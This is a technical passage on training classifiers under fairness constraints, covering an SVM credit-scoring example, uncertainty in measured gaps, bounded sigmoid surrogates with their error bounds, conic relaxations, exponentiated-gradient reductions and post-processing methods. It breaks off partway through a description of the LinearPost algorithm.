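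Song and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) without age as an input. They weighted a missed delinquency four times as heavily as a false alarm (α = 0.2), because with equal weights the SVM flagged none of the delinquent borrowers. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on 120,000 records and predicting the other 30,000 in each fold, so that every borrower's prediction came from a model that had not been trained on that borrower.

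| λ | Size of the gap | Cost-weighted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1273 | 0.0401 |
| 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0399 |
| 2 | 0.489 | higher |

For comparison, flagging nobody gives a gap of zero and a risk of 0.8 × 0.0668 = 0.0535. The model with λ = 0.9 is therefore useful as well as apparently fair.

The fairness term equals 0.021λ times the difference in mean score between older and younger delinquent borrowers (older minus younger). The term raises the younger group's scores, so the original SVM must have detected young delinquents less often. Since the SVM detected 36.4% of all delinquents, the rates were about 24% for the young and 37% for the rest. The data include only 217 young delinquents, so closing the gap meant detecting about 28 more of them, which helps explain why the overall risk barely changed.

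The reversal after λ = 0.9 has two causes. First, the signed fairness term keeps raising the young borrowers' scores after the two groups are equal, so the gap passes through zero and grows in the other direction, which looks like a U on a plot of its absolute value. Second, the slope of the hinge loss is at most 0.8 for a delinquent borrower and 0.2 for anyone else, while the slope of the fairness term grows in proportion to λ. At λ = 0.9, the fairness term's slope with respect to each young delinquent's score is already about 16 times the hinge's.

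Beyond about λ = 1.1, the loss no longer keeps the scores stable, and risk and gap rise together. Song and colleagues warn against treating this range as a continuation of the trade-off, because their theory covers only λ below λ_max. The model with λ = 0.9 dominates the model with λ = 2 and, on the measured figures, the one with λ = 0. Recording the signed gap during a sweep makes it easy to see where it changes sign.

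Logistic regression followed the same pattern but reached its smallest gap, 0.0051, at about λ = 0.4. Its risk was nearly flat up to that point and rose noticeably afterwards. Copying λ = 0.9 from the SVM would have gone well past parity, so λ does not carry over from one loss to another, even on the same data.

### How precise the measured gap is

If a model detects a share p of n delinquent borrowers, the standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.37, this is 0.033 for the 217 young borrowers and 0.005 for the 9,809 older ones. The gap therefore has a standard error of

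√(0.033² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.033.

The SVM's measured gap of 0.0015 has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.07. Classifying one young delinquent differently would change the gap by 0.0046, three times the reported figure. The logistic model's gap of 0.0051 exceeds the SVM's by less than that, so the difference is no reason to prefer the SVM. To measure the gap to within 0.0015 with 95% confidence, a lender would need about 400,000 young delinquents, or about 275 million records at the dataset's proportions.

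The original gap of 0.1273, by contrast, is more than four standard errors from zero. This is good evidence that the unpenalised SVM treated the groups differently and that the penalty substantially reduced the difference, but the study cannot show that the remaining gap is a fraction of a percentage point. The drop in risk from 0.0401 to 0.0399 is too small to count as an improvement, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.0004. The standard error of the difference is smaller, because both models were evaluated on the same borrowers, but it depends on how many decisions changed.

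### The bias from picking the best model

Song and colleagues chose λ = 0.9 using the same predictions from which they reported the gap, but the interval above is calculated as if λ had been fixed in advance. The measured gap changes sign during the sweep, so on almost any sample some λ will have a measured gap close to zero. Suppose sampling error shifts the measured gap by about the same amount at neighbouring values of λ. If the error is +0.03, the λ with a measured gap of zero has a true gap of −0.03. Across samples, the absolute value of the true gap at the chosen λ then averages about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.026, even though the reported gap is always close to zero.

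The bias also arises when none of the models is fair. If 20 models all have a true gap of 0.05, and their measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 0.033, each model has an 8% chance of a measured gap below 0.01. The chance that at least one model has such a gap is 80%. Models tested on the same people have correlated errors, which lowers this chance, but the smallest of many measured gaps is still too low on average.

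Testing on fresh data removes the bias. When a group is too small for a three-way split, nested cross-validation is a reasonable substitute. The developer chooses λ within each training portion and then tests that choice on the portion left out. All 217 young delinquents then contribute to the final estimate without influencing the choice of λ for the model tested on them. However, the estimate describes the whole training procedure, and the final model may perform somewhat better or worse.

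### Setting the constraint so that it holds on new data

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, show that if training limits only the measured gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds the limit approaches one half in large samples. When the limit binds, minimising the loss pushes the measured gap up to the limit, and the true gap is then about equally likely to be above or below it.

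The obvious correction is a safety margin:

(measured gap) + z·s/√n ≤ τ.

Here s/√n is the standard error, and z is 1.645 for a 95% chance that the limit holds. In the credit example the margin is 1.645 × 0.033 = 0.054. With τ = 0.10, the measured gap may be at most 0.046 in either direction. With τ = 0.05, the margin is larger than τ, so no measured gap would be small enough to show at 95% confidence that the requirement is met.

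This margin is hard to impose during training because s depends on the model, which generally makes the constraint non-convex even if the relaxed gap is convex. Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold for every reweighting of the training examples within a chi-squared distance of z²/n from equal weights. The worst reweighting gives extra weight to the people who contribute most to the gap, which raises the measured gap by approximately z·s/√n. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so a convex relaxed gap stays convex. The method also needs no separate estimate of s.

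Xue and colleagues tested this approach with logistic regression on the Adult data, using demographic parity tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05. Across 100 repetitions, ordinary training met the tolerance on test data about half the time. Their versions, designed to meet it with probability 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, did so about as often as intended. The 95% version had an error rate about 2% higher than ordinary training.

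The guarantee is a large-sample result for smooth functions and a fixed set of parameters, and it applies only to the quantity in the constraint. If that quantity is the relaxed gap, the decisions may still be unfair, so for fairness constraints Xue and colleagues use a surrogate to compute gradients but the real gap to update the multiplier. Several constraints are also harder to satisfy together. If four independent binding constraints each hold with probability 95%, all four hold with probability of only 81%, so each needs a wider margin.

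In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) instead have one part of the algorithm fit the model on training data and another enforce the constraints on an independent validation set. In their experiments, the constraints then held much better on new data. Xue and colleagues object that splitting the data does not let the user set the probability of a violation precisely.

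A third option leaves training alone and tests the finished models. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced the approach, and *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the algorithm. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that the true risk is at or above the limit. If the measured average over m calibration records is below the limit by d, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of

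exp(−2md²).

The algorithm keeps only the candidates that pass after a correction for the number of tests. With the stated probability, none of these candidates is bad, so any of them is safe to choose.

We can apply this to a fairness gap by replacing m with n_A·n_B/(n_A + n_B), which is 212 for the delinquent borrowers. The table shows how far below τ the measured gap must be for 95% confidence if all 217 young delinquents are available for testing. The second column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by 20.

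| Method | One model, chosen beforehand | Any of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (normal approximation) | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.084 | 0.119 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size, but it requires a wider margin. Comparing 20 models instead of one also widens the margin considerably, so it helps to discard weak candidates on other data first.

### Uncertainty in the whole curve

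Sampling error can also make one training method look better than another. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, evaluated the same model on two test splits of COMPAS. One trade-off curve looked clearly worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%.

Taufiq and colleagues address this with confidence intervals for the best attainable gap at each level of accuracy. For the upper end, suppose a model's accuracy is at least 84% with 97.5% confidence, and its gap is at most 0.06 with 97.5% confidence. Then, with at least 95% confidence, a gap of 0.06 or less is attainable at 84% accuracy, because this model attains it. The lower end is less secure because a better model may exist that nobody has trained. They estimate the possible improvement from a few separately trained models, usually two, so the lower end is plausible but not guaranteed.

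A single neural network can trace the curve if it takes λ as an additional input and sees many random values of λ during training. Training this network took about 105 minutes, compared with roughly 100 minutes for each of the 40 runs in an ordinary sweep. The saving matters less for a convex linear model, where the solution for one value of λ is a good starting point for the next.

The intervals also give a fairer comparison of methods. Across the tabular, image and text datasets, the gap exceeded the upper end of the interval for 14% of the models trained with a linear relaxation and 33% of those trained with a log-sigmoid surrogate. Nearly all the other models fell within the interval, so sampling error could explain their apparent shortfall.

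Taufiq and colleagues conclude that a uniform tolerance, such as 10% for every dataset, is impractical. On Adult and COMPAS the smallest attainable demographic parity gap grew gradually with accuracy, while on CelebA it rose sharply above 90% accuracy. They call the gaps inside their intervals "permissible". That word goes too far, because a curve shows how much accuracy is lost at a given tolerance, not whether the remaining gap is acceptable. A legal limit stays the same even if past discrimination has made a dataset harder to fit fairly. Whoever is responsible for the decisions should therefore set τ from the law and the likely harm, then use the curve to check whether any available model meets it at an acceptable risk. If none does, they can look for better data, decide not to deploy the classifier, or relax τ openly and give their reasons.

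## Tighter approximations when the convex one is too loose

No convex surrogate can follow the step function closely everywhere, because the step stays between 0 and 1 and a convex function bounded on the whole line is constant. If the gap in decisions remains too large at every setting of a convex relaxation, a developer can switch to a bounded surrogate and accept a non-convex problem, or keep the problem convex and give each person an extra variable that ties the fairness constraint to the loss.

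### Bounded surrogates

The most familiar bounded surrogate is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth propose it as a replacement for the yes/no decision. Yao and colleagues generalise it to σ(wt), where the scale w > 0 controls how steeply the curve rises at zero.

For the eight applicants, whose real gap is 0.5, the sigmoid gap is 0.120 at w = 1 and 0.500 at w = 10. At w = 1, an accepted applicant with a score of 1 counts as 0.73 of an acceptance, and a rejected one with a score of −1 counts as 0.27. At w = 10, both values are within 0.0001 of the actual decisions, 1 and 0.

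The sigmoid can also limit the gap from both above and below without the conflict that made the two hinge constraints infeasible. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), writing one group's acceptance rate as one minus its rejection rate doesn't change the relaxed gap, so both limits can use the same function.

Khatti and colleagues use a different function, which they call the smoothed step and build with smoothing methods from the optimisation literature. A standard method of this kind averages the step over small random shifts of the threshold. Shifts from a logistic distribution give the sigmoid. If the shifts never exceed some width h, the average is exactly 0 below −h and exactly 1 above h. One example of such a function is

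φ(t) = 1/2 + (3t/h − t³/h³)/4 for t between −h and h.

With h = 1, the approximation equals the real gap for the eight applicants because none of their scores lies strictly between −1 and 1.

The right scale w depends on the units of the score. It must be at least ln((1 − γ)/γ)/d for σ(wt) to be within γ of the decision for everyone at least d from the threshold. With γ = 0.01 and d = 0.1, w must be at least about 46. Scale is easy to overlook when a model outputs a probability and the developer applies the surrogate to its distance from 1/2. That distance never exceeds 0.5, so an unscaled sigmoid ranges from 0.38 to 0.62, and the relaxed gap can't exceed 0.25 even if the classifier accepts all of one group and none of the other.

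### Bounding the real gap

Suppose that every surrogate value is within γ of the decision it replaces, which means at least 1 − γ for accepted people and at most γ for rejected people. Suppose also that the relaxed gap lies between −ε and ε. As before, the real gap minus the relaxed gap is B's average error 1(f > 0) − φ(f) minus A's. Each average lies between −γ and γ, so the two gaps differ by at most 2γ, and

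|real gap| ≤ ε + 2γ.

If the surrogate stays between 0 and 1, we can do better. An accepted person's error is then between 0 and γ, and a rejected person's is between −γ and 0. Let r_B and r_A be the acceptance rates, with B's the higher. B's average error is at most γr_B, and A's is at least −γ(1 − r_A). Therefore

gap ≤ ε + γr_B + γ(1 − r_A) = ε + γ(1 + gap),

which rearranges to

gap ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

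For the eight applicants at w = 1, ε is 0.120 and γ is 0.269. The first bound is 0.66, and the second is 0.53, which is close to the real gap of 0.5.

The preprint by Khatti and colleagues states the bound as ε + γ. This is too small, because it would limit the gap for the eight applicants to 0.389, but their actual gap is larger. The proof rescales the surrogate to run from −1 to 1, which doubles every error, but leaves γ unchanged. The mistake has little effect for a steep surrogate. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the corrected bound is 0.061 instead of 0.060.

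Yao and colleagues give a bound of ε/2 + γ for σ(wt), which would limit the applicants' gap to 0.33. But their proof assumes that the surrogate passes through the origin, so it applies to 2σ(wt) − 1, not σ(wt). Using that function doubles both ε and γ, so their formula then matches ε + 2γ, where ε and γ are the original values for σ(wt).

The bound also remains useful when some people are near the threshold. A sigmoid is never on the wrong side of 1/2, so nobody's error exceeds 1/2. If 5% of each group have errors above γ, the first bound grows by at most 0.05. Yao and colleagues prove a similar result and conclude that a moderate w can be enough, because a few exceptions have little effect.

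The number of exceptions depends on the fitted model, and training under a fairness constraint can move many scores towards zero. The bound is therefore more useful for choosing w than for certifying a finished classifier, whose actual gap the developer can measure.

### The cost of a steep surrogate

The slope of σ(wt) is wσ(wt)(1 − σ(wt)). As w grows, the slope becomes large at the threshold and vanishes almost everywhere else. The table shows this effect for the eight applicants, where L is again the largest rate at which the slope changes.

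| Scale w | Relaxed gap | Largest real gap the second bound allows | Slope at a score of ±1 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.501 | 0.210 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.033 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 9.6 |

Increasing w from 1 to 10 makes the relaxed gap almost exact, but divides the slope at a score of −1 by more than 400. The fairness term then does little to raise that score during gradient descent, which is the original problem with the step function. The cubic function above is worse at h = 1, because its slope is exactly zero for all eight applicants. L also grows with the square of w, whereas for a softplus it grows only in proportion to β.

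Steepness can also create local minima. Take a member of A with a negative label and a score t, and suppose the fairness term rewards accepting this person by σ(10t). Their part of the objective is

log(1 + e^t) − σ(10t).

The objective has a minimum of about −0.10 at t = 0.27, where the classifier accepts the person. But at t = −1 the slope is 0.27, almost all of it from the logistic loss, so gradient descent lowers the score. As t falls, the objective approaches 0, and gradient descent never reaches the better solution on the other side of the threshold. Starting with a small w and raising it gradually, or training from several starting points, makes this failure less likely but can't rule it out.

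In practice, a moderately steep sigmoid can still work well. Yao and colleagues compared the general sigmoid σ(wt) with three unbounded surrogates (linear, hinge and softplus) for a linear classifier on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset. The sigmoid gave smaller real gaps, with comparable accuracy and less variation between runs. They attribute this to people with extreme scores, who made up 7.6% of the Adult test data and 5.1% of the COMPAS test data in a model with the linear constraint.

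They also propose a way to correct any surrogate during training. It multiplies one group's surrogate by a factor k, chosen after each round so that the relaxed gap equals the current real gap, and then retrains the model. If A is the group being rescaled, then

k = (B's average surrogate − real gap)/(A's average surrogate).

For the eight applicants and the plain sigmoid, k = (0.560 − 0.5)/0.440 = 0.14. In the experiments, the correction made unbounded surrogates fairer but sometimes made the sigmoids slightly less fair. With the linear surrogate, A's average score is 0, so k is undefined and the correction cannot be applied.

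### Ratio constraints on Adult and Law School

Khatti and colleagues put bounded surrogates into hard constraints on the ratio of acceptance rates. They trained their models with sequential quadratic optimisation, which at each step replaces the constraints with their tangents and solves the resulting quadratic program. On Adult, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers on data from 26,048 people, with sex as the protected attribute. On Law School, a dataset from a study of bar passage, they trained a linear model with a sigmoid output on data from 16,638 people, with race as the protected attribute.

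They first varied the minimum ratio and measured the ratio the decisions achieved. Without scaling, the smoothed step came close to the minimum, while the sigmoid fell well short. When they multiplied the input of both functions by 50, both matched the minimum closely, so the scale seems to matter more than the choice of function. The constraints only began to bind at a ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 on Law School and 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult, near the ratios in the labels (0.78 and 0.36).

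Khatti and colleagues also tried limiting the covariance. This could reach the same ratios, but they could not predict the ratio from the limit. A steep surrogate therefore saves the developer much of the calibration described in the previous section.

The second experiment compared these constraints with a penalty on the squared relaxed gap. The constrained models met the requested ratio with little loss of accuracy. With the penalty, unfairness on Law School sometimes rose as the penalty became stronger, and reaching a chosen ratio would have required extensive tuning on both datasets. Khatti and colleagues attribute this to increasingly difficult optimisation problems. That is plausible, because a stronger penalty can never increase the relaxed gap of an exact minimiser, even in a non-convex problem. But the two methods are not fully comparable, because the penalty applies to a difference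 between rates, while the constraints and the evaluation use a ratio.

The third experiment added a criterion called equal impact, which also has a minimum ratio. The table gives accuracy when each minimum is 0.8. The last row is the accuracy of giving everyone the more common label, calculated from the label counts.

| Constraint | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 90.1% | 81.4% |
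| Equal impact | 89.9% | 84.6% |
| Both | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| Same decision for everyone | 89.1% | 75.6% |

On Law School, the second constraint made no real difference. On Adult, the model that satisfied both constraints was 69.3% accurate for men and 88.8% for women, barely better than the 69.1% and 88.8% that rejecting everyone would give. The network probably rejected almost everyone. A ratio constraint of the form 0.8 × (one rate) ≤ (other rate) allows this because both rates can be zero. A minimum acceptance rate would rule it out.

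All these results are on the training data. An appendix reports similar accuracy and unfairness on the test data, but the close match between requested and achieved ratios is mainly evidence about optimisation.

The non-convex constraints also slowed training on Adult, where runs on a laptop averaged 149 minutes with the covariance constraint, 217 with the scaled sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed step. On Law School, all three took about 11 minutes. Khatti and colleagues argue that the time saved on tuning outweighs the extra training time. The scaled sigmoid looks like the better first choice because it matched the requested ratios about as well as the smoothed step and trained faster on Adult.

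### Runaway scores in deep networks

An earlier argument for bounded surrogates came from deep learning. A linear fairness term can overpower the loss if λ is too large. In 2021, Bendekgey and Sudderth derived a critical value of λ for a single feature and showed that neural networks make the problem more likely.

Take a penalty of λ times the difference in mean scores, and a feature that is never negative and has a higher mean in B than in A. Lowering the feature's weight by 1 reduces the relaxed gap by the difference between those means. The logistic loss rises by at most the population average of the feature, counted only for people with positive labels. If λ times the first number exceeds the second, the objective falls without limit as the weight goes to minus infinity. The critical penalty weight is

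λ* = (average of the feature, counting only positive labels)/(mean in B − mean in A).

Suppose 6% of B and 1% of A have a certain job, and 1% of the whole population have both that job and a positive label. Then λ* = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. On Adult, the job category of protective services gave a λ* of about 0.066. Few people have such jobs, so the problem hardly affected accuracy, but the probabilities the model assigned to the true labels became far worse.

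A fixed dataset may contain no feature with such a low λ*, but a deep network learns its own features and may learn one that does. A feature that is active only for members of B with negative labels has a λ* of zero, so any positive penalty makes the objective unbounded. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained an image network from random starting weights to recognise smiles on CelebA, the linear penalty failed almost immediately, and the average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than with other surrogates. The failure was milder on a second face dataset and on Yelp reviews, where they started from pre-trained networks. They suspect that pre-training keeps a model from learning features that improve only the fairness term.

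The networks in these experiments are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on their design. It also shows why a bounded surrogate avoids this problem. The loss is never negative and a sigmoid gap is never below −1, so the penalised objective can't fall below −λ.

The sigmoid was slightly less accurate than other surrogates on the large datasets, which Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute to extra local minima. Like the sigmoid, the convex upper bound built from the softplus can't degenerate, but it gave worse probabilities, perhaps because it penalises confident predictions.

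They also tested a compromise in which the fairness term has the same form as the logistic loss. For demographic parity, if B is the favoured group, this amounts to reweighting the training examples:

| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 + λ/p_A | 1 − λ/p_A |
| Group B | 1 − λ/p_B | 1 + λ/p_B |

With equally large groups and λ = 0.1, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, so the loss penalizes rejecting a qualified member of A more than rejecting a qualified member of B. For a linear model, the problem stays convex as long as no weight is negative, so λ can be at most the smaller group's share. This version performed very well and never degenerated in the paper's tests, though its theoretical guarantees are weaker than the sigmoid's. Training a deep network is already non-convex, so giving up a convex surrogate loses less there than in a linear model. On the second face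 dataset, a convex kernel model trained with SearchFair was much less accurate than the networks.

### Keeping convexity by bringing in the loss

*Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) instead starts from a mixed-integer model, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each person gets a variable z that is 1 if the classifier accepts them and 0 if it rejects them. The gap is then the average z in B minus the average z in A, which is linear in z. Linking z to the score is the difficult part.

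The usual link is

−M(1 − z) ≤ f ≤ Mz,

where M is at least as large as any score could be. To get a convex problem, we let z take any value between 0 and 1. But then z = 1/2 is allowed for everyone whose score lies between −M/2 and M/2. For large enough M, the relaxed problem can therefore report a gap of zero for any classifier, and the fairness constraint does nothing. Deza and colleagues show that the linear and hinge constraints correspond to versions of this weak relaxation in which M is a tuning parameter instead of a valid bound.

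Their stronger relaxation makes a fractional z costly. It treats a person with z = 1/2 as a mixture of an accepted half, whose score can't be negative, and a rejected half, whose score can't be positive. The two scores must average to the person's real score f, and the objective includes the average of the two losses. In general, the accepted share is z. If f is positive, the cheapest mixture gives the rejected share a score of 0 and the accepted share a score of f/z, at a cost of

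z·ℓ(f/z) + (1 − z)·ℓ(0).

The first term is the perspective of the loss ℓ. It is jointly convex in f and z, so the whole problem stays convex for a linear score. The relaxation is called conic because its constraints describe convex cones, which specialised solvers can handle. For a single person, it is the tightest convex relaxation.

For the logistic loss, the extra cost of z = 1/2 depends on how clear the decision is:

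| Distance of the score from zero | Extra loss at z = 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.299 |

In the weak relaxation, all three would be zero. For the eight applicants, the solver can report a gap of zero without changing any scores. The solution that adds the least loss sets z = 1/3 for the three rejected members of A and z = 2/3 for the three accepted members of B. This adds 0.052 to the loss of each of the six, or 0.039 to the average over all eight. Training will therefore change the scores if that closes the gap with a smaller increase in average loss. Otherwise, the solver can still report a gap of zero while the real gap is 0.5.

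### How well the conic relaxation works

Deza and colleagues first tested the relaxation on small synthetic regression problems with up to 100 people, where they required similar prediction rates at 41 thresholds. Its optimal value was on average 16.9% below the objective of the best known solution, compared with 76.9% for the weak relaxation, and each solution took about a quarter of a second. The relaxation became looser as the fairness requirement became stricter, with the gap growing from 1.9% at a fairness penalty of 0.01 to 45.5% at 0.5.

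With a single threshold, the relaxation has another weakness. As the table of extra losses shows, a fractional decision adds almost no loss for someone with a score close to zero, so the fitted models tended to give many people such scores. A small change in the features can then reverse those decisions, and the models were much less fair on new data.

To prevent this, Deza and colleagues added artificial thresholds on both sides of zero. If one group's scores cluster just above zero and the other group doesn't have a similar share there, this counts as a violation at the nearby thresholds. They tested this on 1,000 people from CelebA, half for training, with logistic regression on 38 yes/no features. With 15 thresholds between −3 and 3, the relaxation reached levels of fairness that the linear constraint and the hinge pair could not. On test data, it performed about as well as an exact solution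 of the mixed-integer problem.

Even so, the relaxation can only narrow the real gap so far, because a stronger penalty has no further effect once the fractional gap is zero. On the synthetic data, the models rarely got below 0.07 on a measure that compares the smaller group with the whole population. That group made up a quarter of the people, so 0.07 corresponds to a gap of about 0.09 between the two groups, well above a tolerance of 0.05.

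They then use the relaxed solution as the starting point for coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. With the other weights fixed, each person crosses a given threshold at a single value of that weight. Between these values no decision changes, so the real gap is constant. The best value is therefore either a crossing point or the value that minimises the loss alone, and the algorithm can check them all using the actual decisions. The result depends on the starting point. In the synthetic tests, starting from the relaxed solution worked better than starting from the most accurate model or from a model with all weights at zero.

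At a crossing point, a person's score is exactly at the threshold, and the algorithm may count them as accepted or rejected, whichever reduces the gap. The deployed rule may therefore produce a larger gap than the algorithm computed.

The average training times show what each step costs:

| Task | Conic relaxation | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting law school grades, 2,000 records | 4 seconds | 45 seconds |
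| The same, 20,649 records | 56 seconds | 628 seconds |
| Logistic regression on Adult, 2,000 records | 50 seconds | 188 seconds |

These times are short, but the datasets are small, and logistic regression took over ten times as long as least squares on the same number of records. The relaxation also needs a separate z for every person at every threshold, so 15 thresholds would require 2.25 million of these variables for the 150,000 borrowers in the credit study. A developer with that much data could fit the relaxation to a random sample, provided it contains enough members of the smaller group, and then measure the real gap on the remaining records.

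## Comparison with reductions, post-processing and exact optimisation

Three other families of methods keep the count of favourable decisions instead of replacing it with a surrogate. Reductions choose at random among several classifiers, post-processing adjusts the decisions of a model trained without a constraint, and mixed-integer optimisation searches over the decisions directly.

### Reductions: mixing several classifiers

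*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) trains a list of classifiers and gives each one a probability. For each person, the system draws a classifier at random with these probabilities and applies it. The mixture's error rate and expected acceptance rates are linear in the probabilities, as with the coin toss that made the trade-off curve convex. Finding the mixture with the lowest error within a fairness limit is therefore a convex problem that needs no surrogate for the step function.

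The problem has one variable for every classifier the model class contains, which is usually infinitely many. The algorithm finds the useful ones by treating the problem as a game. One player picks classifiers to minimise error plus a charge for unfairness, and the other sets the charges. For demographic parity, each group's acceptance rate may differ from the overall rate by at most ε. With two groups this gives four inequalities, one for each group and direction, and each has a multiplier λ_k. A cap Λ limits the sum of the multipliers. Each round has four steps:

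1. Set λ_k = Λ·exp(θ_k)/(1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)), where every θ starts at zero.
2. Train a classifier in which accepting a member of group g costs an extra λ_g/p_g − Σλ. Here λ_g is the multiplier for "too high" minus the one for "too low", p_g is the group's share of the population, and Σλ adds up λ_g over the groups.
3. Measure the classifier's real acceptance rates and raise each θ_k by η times the amount by which it breaks inequality k. If there is room to spare, θ_k falls.
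4. Add the classifier to the mixture, with equal weight for every round so far. Stop when neither player could gain more than ν by changing its choice.

The update in step 3 gives the method its name, exponentiated gradient.

Suppose the true labels of the eight applicants in the earlier example match the original decisions, so one member of A and three members of B are qualified. Suppose also that the model can produce any combination of decisions, and let ε = 0.05, η = 1 and Λ = 2.

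In the first round all four multipliers are 0.4 and cancel out. The classifier accepts the four qualified people and makes no errors. The overall acceptance rate is 1/2, so B is 0.25 too high and A is 0.25 too low. Two inequalities are broken by 0.20, and the other two have 0.30 to spare. The multipliers become 0.50 and 0.30. Their difference is 0.195 before rounding, and dividing by the group share of 1/2 gives a charge of 0.39 for accepting a member of B and a discount of 0.39 for accepting a member of A. The second round therefore uses these costs:

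| | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Cheaper decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 1 | −0.39 | accept | 1.39 |
| A, unqualified | 0 | 0.61 | reject | 0.61 |
| B, qualified | 1 | 0.39 | accept | 0.61 |
| B, unqualified | 0 | 1.39 | reject | 1.39 |

The decision with the lower loss is the training label, and the difference between the two losses is the weight. No label has changed, so the learner returns the same classifier. The penalty rises to 0.74 in the third round and 1.04 in the fourth. At 1.04, accepting a qualified member of B has a higher loss than rejecting them, and the learner returns a classifier that accepts all of A and none of B.

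With small enough steps, the mixture settles at about 73% of the first classifier and 27% of the second. The expected gap is 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 1 ≈ 0.1, the largest that ε allows, and the expected error is 20%. A fixed rule for these eight people would need equal rates to stay within 0.1, which requires two wrong decisions, an error of 25%. The mixture is more accurate, but it rejects a qualified member of B whenever the draw picks the second classifier.

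### What the reduction guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's error is at most 2ν above the best possible, plus sampling error. The mixture can exceed the fairness limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/Λ, plus a sampling error that depends on the size of each group. For two groups and demographic parity, the algorithm needs at most 16Λ²·ln 5/ν² rounds. Keeping the optimisation part of the fairness error near 0.05 requires Λ = 20, and with ν = 0.01 the bound is then about 100 million rounds. Each round trains a classifier, so running that many is impractical, and one of the experiments below used 50. The bound is a worst case, so the stopping test in step 4 is a better guide for developers.

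The trained classifier does not need group membership to make decisions. The method covers any criterion that compares rates within fixed sets of people, including equal opportunity and equalized odds. It does not cover equal precision, which compares rates among accepted people, because that set changes with the classifier.

If random decisions are unacceptable, a developer can train one classifier for each combination of constraint penalties on a grid and choose among them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, this sometimes failed to reach the smallest fairness gaps on the training data but did about as well as the randomised mixture on test data. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which is too many to search.

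Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the algorithm to more than two classes. They require every group to have the same probability of receiving each possible prediction, so nobody has to name one outcome as favourable. With five classes and two groups, demographic parity requires 20 inequalities and equalized odds requires 100. The learner still solves a weighted classification problem in each round. They tested the method against six baselines on seven multi-class and three binary datasets, and report a best-case fairness improvement of 92%.

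Their version can also impose several fairness definitions at once. Exact demographic parity and exact equalized odds can generally both hold only for a constant classifier, so a developer who combines them should leave some tolerance on each.

### Where the surrogate returns

Step 2 requires finding the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is again a count of yes/no decisions. Finding it exactly is intractable in general for linear classifiers, so Agarwal and colleagues used weighted logistic regression and boosted trees, which minimise a surrogate loss.

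With logistic regression and two groups, the weights in the table equal those in the reweighted logistic loss from the previous section with λ = 0.195. Searching a grid of charges is therefore the same as solving that convex relaxation for a range of λ. The methods differ once the charge exceeds 1, because the relaxation would give some people negative weights and stop being convex, while the reduction reverses those people's labels and keeps the weights positive.

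If the model can represent any function, minimising this weighted logistic loss gives the right decision at every penalty. The penalty has no upper limit like λ_max, because the loss can't fall below zero. This guarantee doesn't hold for a restricted model. In the earlier example with x at 1 and 10, logistic regression rejected everyone although accepting everyone would have caused fewer errors, and it would do the same inside a reduction. The proof of optimality assumes an exact learner, so it doesn't cover this case. However, because the algorithm measures real decisions in every round, a poor learner can't make an unfair mixture look fair on the training data, though it may leave extra errors or a fairness gap that won't close.

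### Post-processing: adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing first fits the probability of a positive label without a fairness constraint, then applies the optimal threshold rules to the fitted probabilities. If the classifier can use group membership and the target is demographic parity, these rules set one threshold per group.

Equalized odds takes slightly more work because it constrains two rates. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, enforce it with a linear programme. Each threshold gives a group one pair of false positive and true positive rates, and choosing at random between two thresholds gives any pair on the line between them. The programme picks one attainable pair per group to minimise the total error, subject to both rates differing by at most r between groups. Exact equality (r = 0) often requires random decisions for the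 group that the model predicts better. In one of their examples, r = 0.05 was enough to avoid randomisation.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cover these criteria for any number of classes, with membership visible or hidden. Their algorithm, LinearPost, works as follows:

1. Train one model for the label and one for group membership. Equal opportunity and equalized odds need the joint probability of group and label.
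2. If the tolerance is strict, calibrate the membership model on further labelled data.
3. On unlabelled data, solve a linear programme for the fairest use of these predictions at the lowest estimated risk. Its dual solution gives a weight for each group and class.
4. For a new person, add to each class's estimated risk the weighted sum of their membership probabilities, and choose the class with the lowest total.

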